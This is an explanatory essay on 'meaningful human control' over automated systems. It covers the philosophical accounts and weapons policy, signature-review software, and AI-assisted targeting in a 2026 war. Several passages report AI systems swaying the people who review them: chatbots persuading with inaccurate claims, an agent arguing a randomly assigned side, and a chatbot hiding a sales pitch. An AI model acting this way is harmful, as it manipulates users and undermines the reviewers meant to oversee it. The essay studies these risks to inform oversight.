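Oversight laws list what reviewers need, such as training and the authority to override a machine. These provisions should achieve "meaningful human control," which means that people have real and informed influence over what a system does and can answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate over weapons that choose their own targets.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit the harm weapons cause, published an early statement of the idea in *Killer Robots* (2013). The British government had promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note on military doctrine suggested that a drone could legally attack based on its own sensors, without human approval, if it could assess the target properly. Article 36 replied that the government needed to specify what it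 meant by human control, because a person sets some of the mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon.

The paper proposed three requirements for every individual attack. The operator and planners must have information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reasons for suggesting a particular target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. On its website, Article 36 asks for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" about each attack.

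*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the phrase "meaningful human control" spread without the words "over individual attacks", so people who used it could mean control over one attack, a whole weapon system or only its critical functions. Article 36 accepted "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement as names for the same or a similar idea, in a passage quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*.

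An operator can meet the requirement for a positive action with a click, but the requirement for information is harder to meet because the machine that suggests a target may also supply the operator's reasons for attacking it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most influential philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that a person can be in the loop without having control, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. To explain what else control requires, they draw on a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

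Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for their everyday actions only if they have "guidance control", which requires the process that leads to the action to respond to reasons. This means that if there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and agree that he ought to go out, but be unable to leave the house. His decision does not respond to a reason he accepts.

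The ownership condition requires that the process also be the person's own. People take responsibility for how they decide when they believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. Ownership fails in cases such as brainwashing, psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging.

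Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to decisions that people and machines make together. Their version of responsiveness to reasons is "tracking", which means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. They take the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a method for detecting whether children are present at a military target. The method tracks this fact only if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they weren't.

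A system must therefore track people's reasons, not just give right answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies using snow as the cue, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labelled a wolf. To track a commander's reasons for an attack, a system would have to change its behaviour if those reasons no longer applied.

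Ownership becomes "tracing", which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has both kinds of understanding, so the system is outside meaningful human control even though everyone meant well. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes such a "responsibility gap" as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

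A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

### Four properties and a flagged ballot

Engineers cannot tell from tracking and tracing what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four more practical properties and illustrates them with self-driving cars and automated hiring. They can also be applied to an election official deciding whether to reject a ballot after software has flagged its signature.

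| Property | Question for the election office |
|---|---|
| Explicit limits on what the system can do and ought to do | May the software reject a ballot, or only accept it or refer it to a person? |
| People and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Does the official know whether a low score means an unusual signature or a poor image? |
| Responsibility does not exceed authority, and authority does not exceed ability | Does the official have the evidence and time to decide either way? |
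| Explicit links between the system's actions and people aware of their responsibility | Can a voter find out who rejected the ballot and who set the software's threshold? |

Clark County's procedure sets good limits on its software, which can accept a ballot but leaves any rejection to people. It is harder to keep the official's picture of a case compatible with the software's, because an official who doesn't know why the software referred a signature may treat a blurred image as a sign of forgery. Showing the reason for the referral beside the signature would help.

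The county's officials have the evidence and authority to judge the ballots they see, but they have no authority over ballots that the software accepts without review, so they shouldn't have to answer for forgeries among those. Whoever chose the threshold is responsible for them. The office should therefore record that choice and the reasons for it, along with each official's decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to know, when they make a decision, that they are responsible for it, and want others to be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it.

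They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. A system can have each property in degrees, and they don't specify how much is enough. The list is therefore more useful for identifying a system that lacks a property entirely than for certifying that a system is adequate.

Suppose an election office does everything on the list. The official knows that the image is clear, takes her time and notices a shaky downstroke missing from the voter's older signature. A colleague agrees, and they reject the ballot and record their reason. But the voter did sign it, and his hand has become less steady. The software's flag had led both officials to look for differences, and two genuine signatures by the same person usually differ somewhere. The office could show that it had all four properties, even though the flag had helped to produce the reason for the rejection.

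### Agreement between a system and a person it has influenced

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the room's temperature. A thermostat's setting also ends up matching the room's temperature, but because the heating has changed the room. Similarly, a reviewer and a machine can agree because the machine follows the reviewer's judgment or because it has changed that judgment.

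The machine is tracking the reviewer if its output would have been different had the reviewer's reasons been different. If the output would have stayed the same, but a different output would have changed the reviewer's reasons, the influence runs from the machine to the person. This was the case for the analysts who took an agent's arguments for their own, since coin flips had determined which side the agent argued.

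Suppose 100 reviewers assess grant applications, and half initially favour a strict standard and half a lenient one. A machine that applied each reviewer's own standard would agree with all 100. So would a machine that always applied the strict standard and persuaded the 50 lenient reviewers to adopt it. The persuasion would show up only in a record of the reviewers' earlier views, not in their final decisions.

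Defenders of the account can reply that the system need not track the reviewer's own reasons, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow it to track those of designers, legislators or policymakers instead. In Nevada, officials may reject a signature only for multiple, significant and obvious differences. A shaky downstroke does not meet that standard, so an arrangement that rejects a signature for one has failed to track the legislators' reasons, whatever the two officials came to believe. The office could detect this failure with test signatures.

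This reply works where the standard is independent of the reviewer. It works less well when someone is choosing a date, a candidate or a sentence that expresses their opinion, because the relevant reasons are their own. If the machine has changed those reasons, its output now matches them, and the tracking condition as stated does not specify whether the earlier or the later reasons count.

### Advice, manipulation and ownership

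The ownership condition applies to the process by which someone decides, not to the origin of each reason, so it does not settle whose reasons they are. A voter who hears an argument from a chatbot and weighs it as she would any other is still making up her own mind. This rule is sensible, since otherwise nobody who had learned something from another person could be responsible for acting on it. But it also allows a great deal of influence without any loss of ownership.

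Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list strong nudging among the things that undermine ownership, but they do not say how strong a nudge must be to do so. Their account suggests that one way to draw the line is to ask whether bad reasons would have worked just as well as good ones. In the large persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned as much from a chatbot's inaccurate claims as from its accurate ones, so their judgment was not responding much to accuracy. But few readers could spot a false entry in an encyclopedia either, and relying on an encyclopedia is reasonable because other people check it. The test therefore has to cover the reliability of the source as well as the alertness of its user.

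Another proposal is to ask whether people would still rely on the output if they knew how the system had produced it. A radiologist who knows that her software sometimes makes mistakes, and follows a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, has received bad advice but has not been manipulated. Someone who trusts a compatibility score that an experimenter made up is mistaken about what they are relying on. People have to be asked before the system influences them, because their answers may change with their preferences. Most readers who chose a book after a chatbot promoted it kept the book even when they learned what the chatbot had done.

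One-sided but honest argument falls between these cases. Every claim may be true, and the user can assess each one, but not what the system left out. Such argument seems closest to manipulation when the selection serves a purpose the user doesn't know about and would object to. An advocate in court also presents only one side, but everyone knows this and expects to hear from the other.

Even a clear line between advice and manipulation would not be enough to protect the reviewer, because tracing is weaker than ownership in one respect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare untraceable systems to manipulated people, whose behaviour responds to "*someone*’*s* reasons" but not their own. Yet tracing requires only one person with the right understanding, anywhere in the chain of design and use. For example, a bookseller might deploy a chatbot that hides its sales pitch, knowing exactly how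 it works and accepting the blame if customers find out. The chatbot tracks the bookseller's reasons and its actions trace back to the bookseller, so it is under meaningful human control, even though the customers who approve the purchases do not control it.

Article 36 avoided this problem by specifying whose reasoning mattered, namely that of the people planning and carrying out the attack. A company that claims its product is under meaningful human control should likewise say which people control it.

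### Tools, colleagues and independence

A more general reply is that other people and tools shape everyone's judgment. Doctors take their reasons from textbooks, and new officials learn from experienced ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the idea that human thinking extends into the tools people use. They also describe a pilot who must trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics because no pilot could check the whole aircraft alone.

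The reply defeats any demand that reviewers' reasons come only from themselves, but it does not show that a reviewer can learn the standard from the machine under review. An auditor may learn accounting from almost anyone, but one who learned it only from the company under audit would tend to accept that company's mistakes. A reviewer likewise needs independence from the particular system under review, which ordinary training and discussion with colleagues can help provide.

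Colleagues are not always a safe alternative. The Greek teachers in the grading experiment stayed well short of the fair grade even when they thought the proposed grade came from another teacher. But colleagues tend to make different mistakes, whereas one model can bias thousands of reviewers in the same direction.

In the pilot example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that pilots have a duty to check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Similarly, a reviewer ought to know whether she can still recognise the machine's errors after months of working with it. She can't find this out by introspection, so her employer has to test her, and the supplier has to build a product that allows such tests.

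### The moral crumple zone

A person who has little control over a system can still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility and so protects the technology, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been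 minor without human failures.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation. Managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators. She sees a similar risk in self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges, although other people had designed the car and decided how to test it.

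Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues intend their rule about responsibility, authority and ability to prevent this kind of scapegoating. They say a manager who merely signs off an AI's hiring recommendations has the final authority but may lack the ability to use it. The rule protects a reviewer whom the machine has influenced less than one who lacks something visible, such as time or access to the file. Investigators at Three Mile Island could point to the missing indicator, but an election official who wrongly rejects a flagged ballot may have had a clear image, enough time and full authority, and her written reasons will make the mistake look entirely her own. Better records of the reviewer's work can strengthen the case against her without revealing the machine's part in the decision.

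*Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that accountability becomes clearer if people can prove that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. Records could therefore also protect a careful official, as long as "reasonable" is judged by what a person could do after seeing the machine's output, rather than by what an investigator can see afterwards.

The philosophical idea of tracing is a fairer way to divide the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead. A reviewer who decides to approve everything without reading it resembles the drunk driver, while one whose employer gives her a persuasive machine, a heavy caseload and no test of her performance is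 closer to the man whose tea was drugged. Most real cases probably fall between the two, and in those cases the blame should be shared.

### The November 2026 weapons conference

Thirteen years after Article 36's paper, states still have not agreed on a binding rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty with 128 member states, which decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist. A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

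The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the issue at the UN Security Council in a speech published by the ICRC (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", since consensus ruled out an immediate treaty mandate.

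Russia is right that the laws of war apply whatever weapon an army uses. They already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm. But Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that these laws do not explicitly require meaningful human control over each attack, and the Ministry of Defence had interpreted them as allowing attacks without it. Article 36 also expected a treaty to stigmatise autonomous weapons and so discourage even states that did not join. Supporters therefore have reason to seek a treaty without the major military powers, although it might have little effect on the weapons themselves if the most advanced militaries ignored it.

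Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to address reviewers who are influenced by the software they supervise. Jurist cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it falls outside that definition, however quickly the person approves. A ban limited to fully autonomous weapons might even encourage armies to add a nominal approval step.

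### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used such software in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence data and supports decisions about targets. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

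One reviewer checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would have had almost two and a half hours. The number of reviewers is not public, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began, so the 86-second figure illustrates the pressure on reviewers but does not estimate the time they had.

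Scholars disagree about whether humans must exercise control just before an attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, some scholars, including Peter Asaro, want a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures in advance, even if nobody intervenes during the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can come earlier, but doubt that current procedures ensure that commanders understand the technology well enough.

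Earlier control seems more realistic at 1,000 targets a day, but a judgment made weeks in advance holds only if the facts stay the same or someone notices when they change. An army could also limit its strikes to the number of targets its reviewers can check properly, and accept a slower campaign.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of the officials, Steven Feldstein, said that armies use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said that the systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, the software was tracking a proxy for the commanders' goal, much as the image classifier detected snow instead of wolves.

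### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports of the death toll range from 150 to 175 people, most of them children. According to Klare, The New York Times cited US officials who said an investigation had found the United States responsible.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg report based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Explained| How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the basic problem as a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the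 site changed.

GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* cautions that people tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence of its use. It says outdated intelligence was the likely cause of the strike at Minab. US forces reportedly believed they were hitting a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Palantir's denial and the press account could both be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on an outdated record, and over-reliance on it is a failing of its users and the organisation that employs them. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders cannot tell how much Maven contributed, or whether anyone who approved the strike had doubts and set them aside.

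If the record was out of date, the targeting process failed Nozick's test whatever role AI played, because it would have identified the site as a military target whether or not children were there. A reviewer who checked a recommendation against the same record would have found that they matched. Having more than 86 seconds would not have helped the reviewer without a recent image or another independent source.

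Tracing would then lead to several people, including those who failed to update the record, those who cut the staff, and whoever approved the strike. Noah Sylvia, a military technology expert at the Royal United Services Institute, told RTÉ that the big question is who is legally and morally accountable. An inquiry that looked only at the final approval could turn the person who gave it into a moral crumple zone. But an inquiry should still scrutinize that person, because the final approval was the last chance to ask how old the information was.
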